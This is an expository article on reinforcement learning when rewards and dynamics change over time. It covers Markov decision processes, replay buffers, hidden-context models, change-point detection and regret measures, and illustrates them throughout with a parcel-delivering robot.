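# Reinforcement Learning When Rewards and Dynamics Change, and Methods That Factorise the Change

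## Markov decision processes and the assumption that they stay fixed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs and robot controllers. Most of its theory assumes that the environment will keep working the same way and that the same things will keep earning reward. Real systems often violate this assumption. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) list drift, wear and changing operating conditions among the causes, and give vehicles under varying loads as an example. Some methods respond by forgetting old experience. Others try to work out what has changed, and a few factorise the change, representing changes in the goal separately from changes in the physical rules. All of these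 methods modify the same standard model, the Markov decision process, so this section describes it first.

### The standard model

In a Markov decision process (MDP), at each discrete time step an agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. The transition dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state, and the reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected reward. "Markov" means that both depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent chooses actions according to its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

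Many tasks divide into episodes: runs that begin in a starting state and stop at a terminal one, after which the agent starts afresh. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it makes the agent prefer quick success. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

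Take a robot that delivers parcels. It starts each episode in a hall with one parcel, and it picks a room (A or B) and a route. The short route takes 2 steps over tiles. The robot gets across with probability 0.95 when the tiles are dry and 0.4 when they are wet, and a fall ends the episode with a reward of 0. The long route takes 5 steps and always succeeds. Handing over the parcel in the right room pays 1, and in the wrong room nothing. With a discount of 0.9, a parcel handed over after $n$ steps of travel is worth $0.9^n$. For the right room, then:

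- short route, dry floor: $0.9^2 \times 0.95 = 0.770$
- short route, wet floor: $0.9^2 \times 0.4 = 0.324$
- long route, either floor: $0.9^5 = 0.590$

The robot should take the short route on a dry floor and the long one on a wet floor.

With only a few routes one can work out such values by hand. In general the number of possible futures explodes, and reinforcement learning relies on a recursion instead, the Bellman equation for the action value:

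$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

On the left, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. $R(s,a)$ is the reward for this step. The sum averages over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The maximum is the value of the best action $a'$ in each of those states, and $\gamma$ discounts the result because it comes one step later. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

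For the short route on a dry floor, the recursion works backwards from the door, where handing over the parcel is worth 1. One step earlier, on the tiles, the value is $0 + 0.9 \times (0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0) = 0.855$. In the hall it is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.855 = 0.770$, as before. (This puts the whole risk of a fall on the second step, but any other split gives the same value in the hall.) If the floor gets wet, the only change is in $p$, where the probability of not falling goes from 0.95 to 0.4, and the value in the hall drops to 0.324. If the parcel should go to B instead of A, $R$ changes but $p$ does not, and every trip to A becomes worthless.

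### Where standard methods use the assumption

$R$ and $p$ in the Bellman equation have no time index because they are assumed not to change over time. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists this stationarity assumption among the key assumptions of the MDP, along with full observability and the Markov property. The same action can still have different results, as when the robot sometimes slips on a dry floor, but the probabilities of those results must stay fixed. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore already conceded in a footnote to *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) that the assumption "may be disappointing", since coping with changing environments is one of the reasons for building learning systems.

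Convergence proofs rely most openly on the assumption that the process stays fixed. The optimal values are the only solution of the Bellman equation, and a procedure called value iteration finds them by starting from any guess and repeatedly replacing it with the result of putting it into the equation's right-hand side. Each such sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with a discount of 0.9, 22 sweeps leave less than a tenth of the original error. If the solution instead shifts by up to $\Delta$ between sweeps, each sweep shrinks the old error by a factor of $\gamma$ and adds up to $\Delta$ of new error. The error then settles at no more than $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times $\Delta$ in the robot's case. Slow drift is therefore tolerable, which fits the remark by Kaelbling and colleagues that many standard algorithms work in slowly varying environments. But a sudden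 change can introduce a large error at once. When the floor goes from dry to wet overnight, the value of the short route falls by 0.446.

Unlike value iteration, Q-learning does not need to know $R$ and $p$. After each observed transition, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ by a fraction called the learning rate. When the agent stores one value per state and action, Q-learning provably converges to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Shrinking the learning rate also relies on stationarity. It makes sense if early and late samples come from the same $R$ and $p$, but if either changes late in training, the agent can barely adjust its estimates. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) concludes that model-free algorithms reach the optimal policy under the assumption that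 transitions and rewards do not vary over time, and that this assumption is invalid in a changing environment.

### Old data and the replay buffer

Q-learning is an off-policy method, so it can learn from actions chosen by any policy, including an earlier version of the agent or a human demonstrator. An on-policy method learns only from actions chosen by its current policy. The practical difference is largely in how many new samples they need. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) criticise popular on-policy algorithms such as PPO for needing new samples for each update of the network. This becomes a burden when every sample is a movement of a real machine.

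Off-policy agents usually keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from which they draw random batches for training. This lets them reuse each transition many times. Random batches are also less repetitive than consecutive transitions, which steadies the training of a neural network. A buffer can hold transitions from much earlier in training. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used one that could hold a million transitions, or 2,000 of their 500-transition episodes.

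Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues introduced, is the off-policy method behind many of the later experiments on changing environments. It trains a policy network, the actor, together with a network that estimates action values, the critic. To the reward it adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, so that the agent keeps trying several actions instead of settling early on one. The critic learns to match the target

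$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\,\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. The origin of each term matters here. The state, the action, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ all come out of the buffer, but the next action $a'$ comes from the current policy. SAC thus makes allowance for the age of the *policy* that collected the data. It makes none for the age of the *world*.

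In a stationary MDP, the probability of slipping on a tile does not depend on when the agent steps on it or which policy chose the step, so a transition from last month is as good a sample of $p$ and $R$ as one from this morning. This is what justifies off-policy learning from old data. If the floor then becomes wet, transitions recorded when it was dry pull the estimates towards dynamics that no longer hold. On-policy methods are less exposed because they discard their data soon after use, though their network weights still carry what they learned before the change. Discarding the buffer is not always the right response because, as Yang and colleagues point out, old transitions become useful again if the old dynamics return.

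Even the division into episodes relies on stationarity. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* that much of the progress in deep reinforcement learning has come in settings where episodes are drawn from one fixed distribution. In those settings, the return of a single episode is a fair sample of what the agent is trying to maximise, and the average over a batch is a good estimate of it. Their counterexample is a taxi-driving agent that meets different traffic and demand in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening. If it tunes its policy to the current pattern, it unlearns the others, even though they will all recur the next day.

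### Making the problem stationary again

Most of the methods for changing environments start from one idea. Let the context $c$ be the variable that fixes which reward function and which dynamics hold now. For the parcel robot the context has two parts, the right room and the condition of the floor, and so four possible values. The value of each choice in the hall depends on it:

| Choice in the hall | A, dry | A, wet | B, dry | B, wet |
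|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, short route | 0.770 | 0.324 | 0 | 0 |
| Room A, long route | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0 | 0 |
| Room B, short route | 0 | 0 | 0.770 | 0.324 |
| Room B, long route | 0 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.590 |

No row is best in every column, so no fixed choice in the hall can be right. But if the state includes the context, "in the hall, parcel for A, floor wet" is simply a different state from "in the hall, parcel for A, floor dry", and each has its own best action. The dynamics of the enlarged problem are

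$$p\big((s',c') \mid (s,c),a\big) = p_c(s' \mid s,a)\; q(c' \mid c)$$

where $p_c$ stands for the dynamics under context $c$ and $q$ gives the probability that one context follows another. (The formula assumes that the agent's own actions do not alter the context: the robot does not spill water.) Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the date. The Bellman equation has a single solution again, and a transition in the buffer stays valid for ever as long as it bears the label of its context.

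This works only if $q$ itself stays fixed. Khetarpal and colleagues show that, even without that condition, any MDP with changing rewards or dynamics becomes stationary once the state includes the time $t$. This helps little, however, because each moment comes only once, so a value learned for one moment need not apply to the next. They acknowledge that the arbitrary case remains unwieldy. A context helps to the extent that it recurs or resembles contexts the agent has met before.

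Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, had a different reservation. They studied contexts that stay the same throughout an episode, such as the age or gender of a website's visitor. Folding such a context into the state splits the enlarged problem into separate blocks with no transitions between them, which in their view weakens the model's ability to generalise. They preferred to keep one set of states and actions and let each context select its own MDP. The two descriptions are mathematically nearly equivalent, and the choice between them matters less for learning than how much the contexts share. A robot that treated its four contexts as unrelated would have to learn twice that wet tiles are slippery, once on the way to A and once on the way to B.

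The larger difficulty is that the agent usually cannot see the context. The robot's camera may show the hall clearly and still miss a film of water on the tiles. The enlarged problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP where the agent's observations give only partial information about the state. The latest observation is no longer enough to choose well, so the agent has to use its history too.

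It can condense that history into a belief, a probability distribution over the possible values of the hidden context. For a context that does not change, Bayes' rule gives the update after each transition:

$$b'(c) \propto b(c)\; p_c(s', r \mid s,a)$$

The agent multiplies its old probability for each context by the probability of what just happened under that context, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the context can change between steps, the agent also passes the belief through $q$. If the robot knows the right room and gives dry and wet a probability of one half each, the short route is worth 0.547, the average of 0.770 and 0.324, so the long route, at 0.590, is the better choice for a single delivery.

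In principle the belief contains everything in the history that an optimal policy needs, but Murphy calls computing exact beliefs and optimal policies in general POMDPs "wildly intractable". Practical agents therefore approximate the belief, often with a neural network that takes recent experience as input. Hallak and colleagues note that in every new episode the agent loses some reward until it has identified the context. Even a perfect method would not avoid this loss. Measured against an agent that knows the context from the start, the total loss therefore keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes, however well the agent has learned what each context is like.

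## Finding out what has changed and choosing a model for it

An agent loses some reward while identifying a hidden context, so this is worthwhile only if ignoring the context would lose more. Some changes can be ignored without loss. In cartpole, a standard test problem, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, varied the pole's mass and length and remarked that neither alters the best policy, since the agent should always push left when the pole falls left. The loss from ignoring a change is worth calculating before building anything to detect it.

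### What a mixed buffer costs

Suppose half of the short-route trips in the parcel robot's replay buffer come from dry floors and half from wet ones, with no labels to tell them apart. The robot then learns a single probability of getting across, 0.675, which is the average of 0.95 and 0.4. This makes the short route worth $0.9^2 \times 0.675 = 0.547$, less than the 0.590 of the long route, so the robot always takes the long route. That is the right choice on a wet floor, but on a dry floor it earns 0.590 instead of 0.770. If dry and wet days are equally common, a robot that knew whether the floor was wet would earn 0.680 per parcel on average, so the mixed buffer reduces its reward by 0.090 per parcel, or 13 per cent.

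A robot that assigns equal probability to dry and wet also gets 0.547, but its belief shifts after a few crossings, while the average over a large buffer hardly changes. The error also tends to last, because a robot that always goes the long way round gathers no evidence that the tiles have dried, except on occasional exploratory trips.

An abrupt change can do more harm than a steady mixture. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 crossings, all from dry floors, and each new crossing replaces the oldest. If the tiles then become wet and stay wet, the robot keeps taking the short route for about 400 trips, even if its estimates follow the buffer perfectly, because the two routes tie when 60 per cent of the crossings in the buffer date from dry floors. On these trips it earns an average of 0.324 instead of 0.590, a total loss of about 107. A buffer ten times as large would make the loss ten times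 as large.

Mixing goals lowers the robot's average reward more than mixing floor conditions does. If half of the data come from days when parcels went to A and half from days when they went to B, all on a dry floor, each room has an estimated value of 0.385. The robot earns that much on average whichever room it picks, half of what it would earn if it knew the goal. The long route was a safe compromise when the floor varied, but there is no such compromise when the goal varies. When both vary, the robot's best option is to take the long route to either room, which earns 0.295 on average, compared with 0.680 if it knew both the goal and the state of the floor. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, observed this kind of averaged behaviour in soft actor-critic.

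### Stale rewards in a replay buffer

A study from July 2026 shows what a changing reward can do to agents that learn from a buffer. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of three agents with QMIX, an off-policy method that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one value for the team. The buffer held 5,000 episodes. To the reward of each task they added a shaping reward, a small bonus meant to guide learning:

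$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad \Phi(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\,\phi_j(s)$$

The five features $\phi_j$ measure things like how close the agents are to their targets and whether they crowd each other. A small language model turned an operator's instruction into the weights $w_j$. While the weights stay fixed, the bonus added when the agents enter a state is subtracted when they leave it, so the bonuses cannot change which policy is best. If the weights change in between, the two amounts no longer cancel, and the best policy may change.

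The team compared four conditions, each with 100,000 training episodes and five random seeds. In Simple Spread, three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, agents must pick up food together. SMAC 3m is a three-against-three StarCraft battle. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

| Shaping weights | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | SMAC 3m |
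|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4 | 0.1 | 98.8 |
| New weights every episode | 15.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| Weights frozen within long phases | 84.1 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
| Weights moved a fifth of the way each episode | 86.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 |

In Simple Spread, success collapsed to between 11.7 and 18.0 per cent with every seed. The bonus was only about 5 per cent of the task's own reward, so its size alone cannot explain the collapse. Keddouri and colleagues blame the changes in the bonus, partly because of their effect on the buffer. The buffer stores each transition with the bonus computed under the weights of that moment, so a batch drawn later mixes rewards from up to 5,000 different sets of weights. This inconsistency did little harm in foraging, because without any bonus the agents almost never discovered how to get food.

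The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from the buffer. The paper proposes three other mechanisms: the lost guarantee, a reward that changes faster than the value estimates can follow, and noisier learning targets. It does not test any of them separately or vary the size of the buffer. With VDN, a simpler way of combining the agents' values, success in Simple Spread fell only from 80.0 to 75.2 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the algorithm. The team chose to change the weights every episode as a limiting case, and no existing system changes them that often.

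A further test was less extreme. The researchers took a trained team with 80 per cent success, switched once to the weights for a new instruction, and trained for 5,000 more episodes with those weights fixed. Success fell to 0.5 per cent or less for all three instructions they tried. A single change of weights was apparently enough to cause this drop, although they report no control run in which training continued with the old weights.

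In this setting the agents could have avoided stale rewards by storing the five features in the buffer instead of the finished bonus. Because they know the new reward function, they could then have recomputed every bonus under the current weights. They could not have updated transitions recorded under old dynamics in the same way, because they cannot tell from a crossing on dry tiles whether the robot would have fallen on wet ones.

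### Questions to ask about a change

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt by taking recent experience as input, without retraining. It describes a change along three axes: its source, its pattern over time and how directly the agent can observe it. For example, "dynamics/recurring/latent" means that the dynamics change among a set of recurring conditions and that the change is hidden from the agent. The axes are also useful for other kinds of agent. The choice of a model also depends on whether the change can happen within an episode and whether the agent causes it.

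The source of the change is the first thing to identify because it determines which old data are still valid. The parcels may have a new destination (reward), the tiles may be wet (dynamics), the camera may have fogged up (observations), or a repair may have swapped the commands for left and right (actions). If only the destination has changed, everything the robot knows about the tiles remains true, but if the commands have been swapped, it can use almost none of its records without correction. States or actions can also appear or vanish, as when a corridor closes. Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, note that one can always treat this as a change in dynamics and rewards by including every possible state and action from the start.

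How conditions change over time determines what the agent should do with outdated data. After an abrupt change, it should stop relying on them at once. Under gradual drift, it does better to give recent data more weight, because transitions from the recent past are only slightly wrong. If conditions recur, it should keep the old data and reuse them when they apply again. Run and Ding warn that a method can look good just because it happens to suit the pattern of change, as when an agent that uses only recent experience faces one-way drift, or one that keeps everything faces the return of old conditions.

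An agent has to estimate its context more often if the context can change within an episode. If the floor changes only overnight, a robot can rely all day on an estimate from its first morning trip, but if someone may mop the tiles during a trip, the estimate can be out of date before the robot uses it. Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive World Models*, tested both cases in simulated running and hopping robots. They took Dreamer, an agent that plans with a learned world model, and added a context estimate that it kept updating from the latest transitions. When they disturbed the joints or altered the masses of body parts, the estimate helped most for changes within an episode, where the agent came close to an oracle. When they changed the goal, Dreamer without the estimate failed in every case.

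How well the agent can observe the change depends partly on its designer. Khetarpal and colleagues distinguish two views of the same situation. In one, the reward function or the dynamics depend on time. In the other, both are fixed and only seem to change because the agent cannot see part of the world. Under the second view, a simple remedy is to make the missing part visible. A moisture sensor on the robot would make the condition of the tiles an ordinary part of the state, so the robot would not have to infer it. Where no sensor can help, evidence may come late or fit several explanations, as when an operator reports only that fewer parcels are getting through.

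Finally, the agent may cause the change itself. Choi, Yeung and Zhang (1999), in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where it does not. A tea break on the tenth floor changes the demand for lifts, and the lifts can neither start nor prevent the break. They concede that in other applications the agent's actions might affect the context. A robot that drives its motors hard wears them out, and in a market other traders who are also learning will react to what the agent does. A person's goals may also shift in response to the agent. A lift controller only has to respond to changes in context, but in these cases a good policy must also account for the contexts it will bring about.

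### Telling a changed reward from changed dynamics

The return alone cannot show which part has changed. Suppose a robot that used to earn 0.770 per parcel on the short route now earns 0.324. The tiles may have become wet, but the robot would earn the same on dry tiles if 58 per cent of the parcels now belonged in the other room.

Two predictors trained on old data can separate these cases. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the reward from the current state, action and next state. The agent runs both on new transitions and compares their errors with those on held-out old transitions.

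| Next-state error | Reward error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | No change, or a change where the agent has not been |
| Higher | As before | Changed dynamics, observations or actions |
| As before | Higher | Changed reward |
| Higher | Higher | Both, or states unlike those in the old data |

When the tiles are wet, the robot falls far more often than predicted but still receives a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. When the destination changes, the robot crosses the tiles as predicted but receives no reward at the original door.

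The reward predictor needs the next state as an input. Suppose the reward comes on arrival, as part of the last step over the tiles. Its expected value is then 0.95 on a dry floor and 0.4 on a wet one, although the reward rule has not changed. A predictor given only the state and the action would wrongly signal a change in that rule. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) proves a general version of this result. If the reward for a given transition changes by at most $L_r$ per step and the dynamics by at most $L_p$, the expected reward can change by up to $L_r + L_p$.

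A single fall is also weak evidence that the floor has changed, because even a dry floor causes a fall in one crossing out of twenty. Surprise is a better measure than the number of wrong predictions. It equals $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. For the dry-floor predictor, a safe crossing has a surprise of 0.05 and a fall has a surprise of 3.0. The average surprise per crossing is 0.20 when the tiles are dry and 1.82 when they are wet.

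The test can also miss changes that the agent's behaviour keeps it from observing. A robot that always takes the long route learns nothing about the tiles, and one that keeps falling never reaches the door, where it would discover a new destination. A new policy may also lead to states absent from the predictors' training data, where both predict badly although nothing has changed. Comparing errors on state–action pairs that were common in the old data helps avoid this false alarm. The agent of Xie and colleagues already has separate predictors for next states and rewards, which it uses to learn a representation of the context.

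### Finding when an abrupt change happened

Rising errors show that something has changed, but the agent also needs to know when, so that it can decide which transitions to trust. Bayesian change-point detection answers both questions with probabilities. Run and Ding cite a 2007 paper by Adams and MacKay for it. The method maintains a probability for each possible run length $\ell$, the number of observations since the last change. When a new observation $x$ arrives, it computes new weights:

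$$w'(\ell+1) = (1-h)\; w(\ell)\; P(x \mid \text{last } \ell \text{ observations})$$

$$w'(1) = h \sum_{\ell} w(\ell)\; P_0(x)$$

$h$ is the assumed probability of a change before any one observation. The first line covers the case where nothing has changed, so the current run becomes one step longer and its weight depends on how well the run's data predict $x$. The second line covers a change just before $x$, which makes the old data irrelevant, so only a general prior $P_0$ applies. Dividing all weights by their sum turns them into probabilities.

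A robot has crossed dry tiles for months, and its known risk of a fall is 5 per cent. We set $h$ to 0.01 and, because the robot has no information about how slippery a changed floor would be, use a prior that treats every risk from 0 to 1 as equally likely. On a changed floor, the probability of a fall is then 1/2 at the first crossing, 2/3 after one fall and 3/4 after two. If the robot now falls three times in a row, the probability that the floor has changed rises to 9 per cent after the first fall, 59 per cent after the second and 96 per cent after the third. After the third fall, the probability that the change came just before the first is 88 per cent, so the robot can set aside the crossings before that first fall.

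Choosing $h$ and the probability at which the robot reacts means trading speed against false alarms. Even on a dry floor, the robot falls twice in a row in about one of every 400 pairs of crossings. A robot that reacted at 50 per cent would mistake these falls for a change, while one that waited for 95 per cent would fall at least once more each time the floor really changed.

An agent can run one such detector on the next-state predictions and another on the rewards. If only the reward detector responds, the agent can keep its whole record of the tiles. The method suits abrupt changes. Slow drift has no single moment of change to detect, and the method treats a recurring condition as new each time. After three falls, the robot estimates the risk of another at about 80 per cent. If it had recognised the wet floor from last month, it could have used the correct figure of 60 per cent.

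### Five models of how the context moves

To do more than detect a change, the agent needs an assumption about how the context changes. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (Ren, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition broad enough for most cases, in which the probability of each context may depend on the current state and on the whole history of states, actions and contexts. The agent's own actions can therefore bring about a new context. But a rule this general leaves too much to learn, and Choi and colleagues call the task impossible if the changes follow no regularity at all. Each of the following five models makes the task manageable with a different restriction.

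#### Time-indexed non-stationary MDP

Lecarpentier and Rachelson give the dynamics and the reward function a time index, $p_t(s' \mid s,a)$ and $r_t(s,a,s')$, and limit how fast they can change:

$$W_1\big(p_t(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p_{t'}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le L_p\,|t-t'|, \qquad |r_t(s,a,s') - r_{t'}(s,a,s')| \le L_r\,|t-t'|$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one into the other. A change therefore counts for less when the new outcomes lie close to the old ones. In the paper's planning problem, the agent knows the present $p_t$ and $r_t$ but not how they will change, so it plans for the worst change the limits allow. The paper's examples are a glider in a changing atmosphere and a vehicle in changing traffic.

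Wear fits this model well. Suppose the tiles are slowly losing their grip, and the probability of getting across, now 0.95, can drop by at most 0.01 a day. If a fall and a safe crossing count as a distance of 1 apart, $L_p$ is 0.01 a day. The short route is better than the long one as long as the probability exceeds 0.729, so even at the fastest rate of wear, the robot can use the short route for 22 days without a new measurement. A burst pipe breaks the assumption because it could lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.4 overnight. To allow for that, $L_p$ would have to be 0.55 a day, and a cautious robot would then take the long route from the second day on.

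#### Hidden-mode MDP

Choi and colleagues' model suits changes that come in jumps. It consists of a small number of MDPs, called modes, that share the same states and actions. The agent sees the state but not the mode. At every step, the mode switches from $m$ to $n$ with a fixed probability $X_{mn}$, whatever the agent does. Natural examples are weather, rush hours and motors that fail suddenly.

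The hidden-mode model has far fewer parameters to learn than a general POMDP description of the same problem, in which the hidden state is the pair of mode and state. With $M$ modes, $N$ states and $K$ actions, the general description has $M^2N^2K$ parameters and the hidden-mode model has $N^2MK + M^2$. For a traffic-light problem with 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, that is 1,152 parameters against 393. In the team's experiments, the smaller model became accurate with less data. They could also fit it to problems with several hundred states, for which the general method did not finish in a reasonable time. *Reinforcement Learning In Switching Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes* also proves that temporal-difference learning, the family to which Q-learning belongs, still converges when a Markov chain governs the switches.

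A hidden-mode model represents the duration of a mode poorly, because with the same chance of a switch at every step, short stays are always more probable than long ones. Hadoux and colleagues object that a lift controller decides about once a second, while a rush hour lasts for hours. If the chance of a switch is set so that a rush hour lasts two hours on average, the model still gives an 8 per cent probability that it ends within ten minutes. They propose drawing a duration $h$ from a distribution $H(m,m',h)$ whenever mode $m$ changes to $m'$, while the agent keeps a belief over both the mode and the time that remains. An ordinary hidden-mode model can reproduce this with extra modes that count down, but their number grows with the longest duration.

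#### Contextual MDP

In the contextual MDP of Hallak and colleagues, each episode has one context, and each context has its own MDP. The model assumes unusually little about the next episode's context, which may be drawn at random, chosen by an adversary or set in any other way. The agent needs no prior distribution over contexts. This suits a system that serves one person after another, each with different preferences. The paper mentions website visitors and diabetes patients whose blood sugar behaves differently depending on age and sex.

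Because the agent assumes no link between episodes, it cannot use one to predict the next and has to learn about each new user from that user's behaviour. If episodes are too short for this, Hallak and colleagues suggest choosing a policy for the worst of the possible contexts. A robot with a single delivery to make on a floor of unknown condition would then take the long route.

#### Hidden-parameter MDP

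Doshi-Velez and Konidaris model the similarity between related tasks, such as swinging bats of different lengths or driving different cars. In their model, a few hidden numbers $\theta$ determine the dynamics, $T(s' \mid s,a,\theta)$. Each task has its own $\theta$, drawn independently from a prior $P_\Theta$ and fixed until the task ends. The agent knows when a new task begins, and the reward function never changes.

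A standard example is a payload, where the robot can tell that it has picked up a new parcel but not how heavy it is. Because weight varies continuously, experience with parcels of 2 and 4 kilograms also helps to predict how one of 3 kilograms will behave. In a cartpole experiment, a model learned from seven combinations of mass and length how these values affect the motion. It then estimated the hidden values for each of 25 combinations from 50 transitions. Its mean squared prediction error was about 30 times smaller than that of a model fitted to those 50 transitions alone. A single model that was fitted to all the earlier poles and ignored their differences did almost as well overall, but its error on one of the four predicted quantities was six times as large.

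Later authors use the name more loosely, so readers have to check which version is meant. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the hidden parameter also affects the reward and may change during an episode. In Gospodinov and colleagues' version, it also affects the reward and what the agent observes.

#### Dynamic-parameter MDP

Xie and colleagues start from the hidden-parameter model but drop the independence between tasks. Their parameter $z$ affects both the dynamics and the reward. It stays fixed during episode $i$ and then moves according to

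$$z^{i+1} \sim p_z(\,\cdot \mid z^i)$$

The agent can learn both what each context is like and which one is likely to come next. One example is a robot that assists a person whose preferences gradually change. The simulations varied the wind, a target speed and the mass of a walking robot.

A simplified calculation shows how much such knowledge helps. Suppose that the tiles stay in the same condition from one day to the next with probability 0.8, and that the robot learns each evening whether they were dry or wet that day. Dry and wet days are equally common in the long run. A robot that ignores the order of days treats the two as equally likely every morning and takes the long route, which is worth 0.590. A robot that knows the pattern takes the short route after a dry day, when the floor is dry with probability 0.8 and the short route is worth 0.680. After a wet day it takes the long route.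 Its average is 0.635, halfway between the average of the robot that ignores the order and that of a robot that always knows the floor's condition.

The drawback is the assumption that nothing changes during an episode. Xie and colleagues admit that this may be unrealistic, and suggest that one way to relax it is to allow infrequent jumps, as the hidden-mode model does.

### Matching the model to the case

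| Model | Defined by | What the context is | How it moves | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-indexed non-stationary MDP | Lecarpentier and Rachelson | Time itself | By a limited amount per step | Wear |
| Hidden-mode MDP | Choi and colleagues | One of a few modes | Jumps at any step, with fixed probabilities | Weather, rush hours |
| Contextual MDP | Hallak and colleagues | Any member of a set of MDPs | New for each episode, by any rule | Preferences of successive users |
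| Hidden-parameter MDP | Doshi-Velez and Konidaris | A few numbers that affect the dynamics | Independent draw for each task | Payloads unrelated to each other |
| Dynamic-parameter MDP | Xie and colleagues | Continuous numbers that affect dynamics and reward | Depends on the previous episode | Drifting preferences of one user |

The same physical cause, such as a changing load, can require different models. Parcels that arrive in random order fit the hidden-parameter model, while a van that gets lighter at every stop fits the dynamic-parameter model because each load predicts the next. The choice depends on the regularity that the agent can exploit, and a stronger assumption is worth making only if the data support it. If each day's weather were independent of the previous day's, a robot that expected dry tiles after every dry day would earn 0.547 on those days instead of 0.590.

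The parcel robot fits none of the five rows well. Its destination may change with every parcel, and someone may tell it the new one. The floor may stay dry for a week and then get wet in the middle of a trip, without warning. If the destination and the floor were treated as a single context with four values, that context would have to follow one rule for how it changes, and the robot would have to learn the transitions from each value to the others separately. It would be more natural to give the destination and the floor separate rules, which is the idea behind the factored non-stationary MDP.

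## Forgetting old data and restarting, and the limits on how well they can work

Any model of the context takes effort to build, whether it treats the destination and the floor separately or together. A much easier remedy is to learn in the standard way but limit the influence of old data. This requires no assumptions about what the contexts are or how they follow one another, and a context model is worth building only if it performs better than this simpler method.

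An agent can forget old data in several ways. With a sliding window, it learns only from its $W$ most recent transitions. With discounting, it keeps all transitions but multiplies their weights by a factor slightly below 1 at every step. A factor of 0.999 gives a total weight of about 1,000, so it acts much like a window of 1,000 transitions. With periodic restarts, the agent deletes everything at fixed intervals and starts learning again.

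### Measuring the loss and the amount of change

Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for each episode separately. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, define it over $M$ episodes as

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(V_m^{*}-V_m^{\pi}\right)$$

where $V_m^{*}$ is the expected return of the best policy for the rewards and dynamics of episode $m$, and $V_m^{\pi}$ is the expected return of the policy that the agent actually uses. Static regret is an easier measure. It compares the agent with the one policy that does best over all episodes together. If dry and wet days are equally common and all parcels go to A, a robot that always takes the long route has no static regret, because no fixed route earns more. Its dynamic regret grows by the 0.090 per parcel calculated earlier.

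The variation budget adds up the sizes of all changes. If rewards and dynamics change only between episodes, it is $\Delta = \Delta_r + \Delta_p$, with

$$\Delta_r=\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\max_{s,a}\left|r_{m+1}(s,a)-r_m(s,a)\right|, \qquad \Delta_p=\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\max_{s,a}\left\|p_{m+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)-p_m(\cdot\mid s,a)\right\|_1$$

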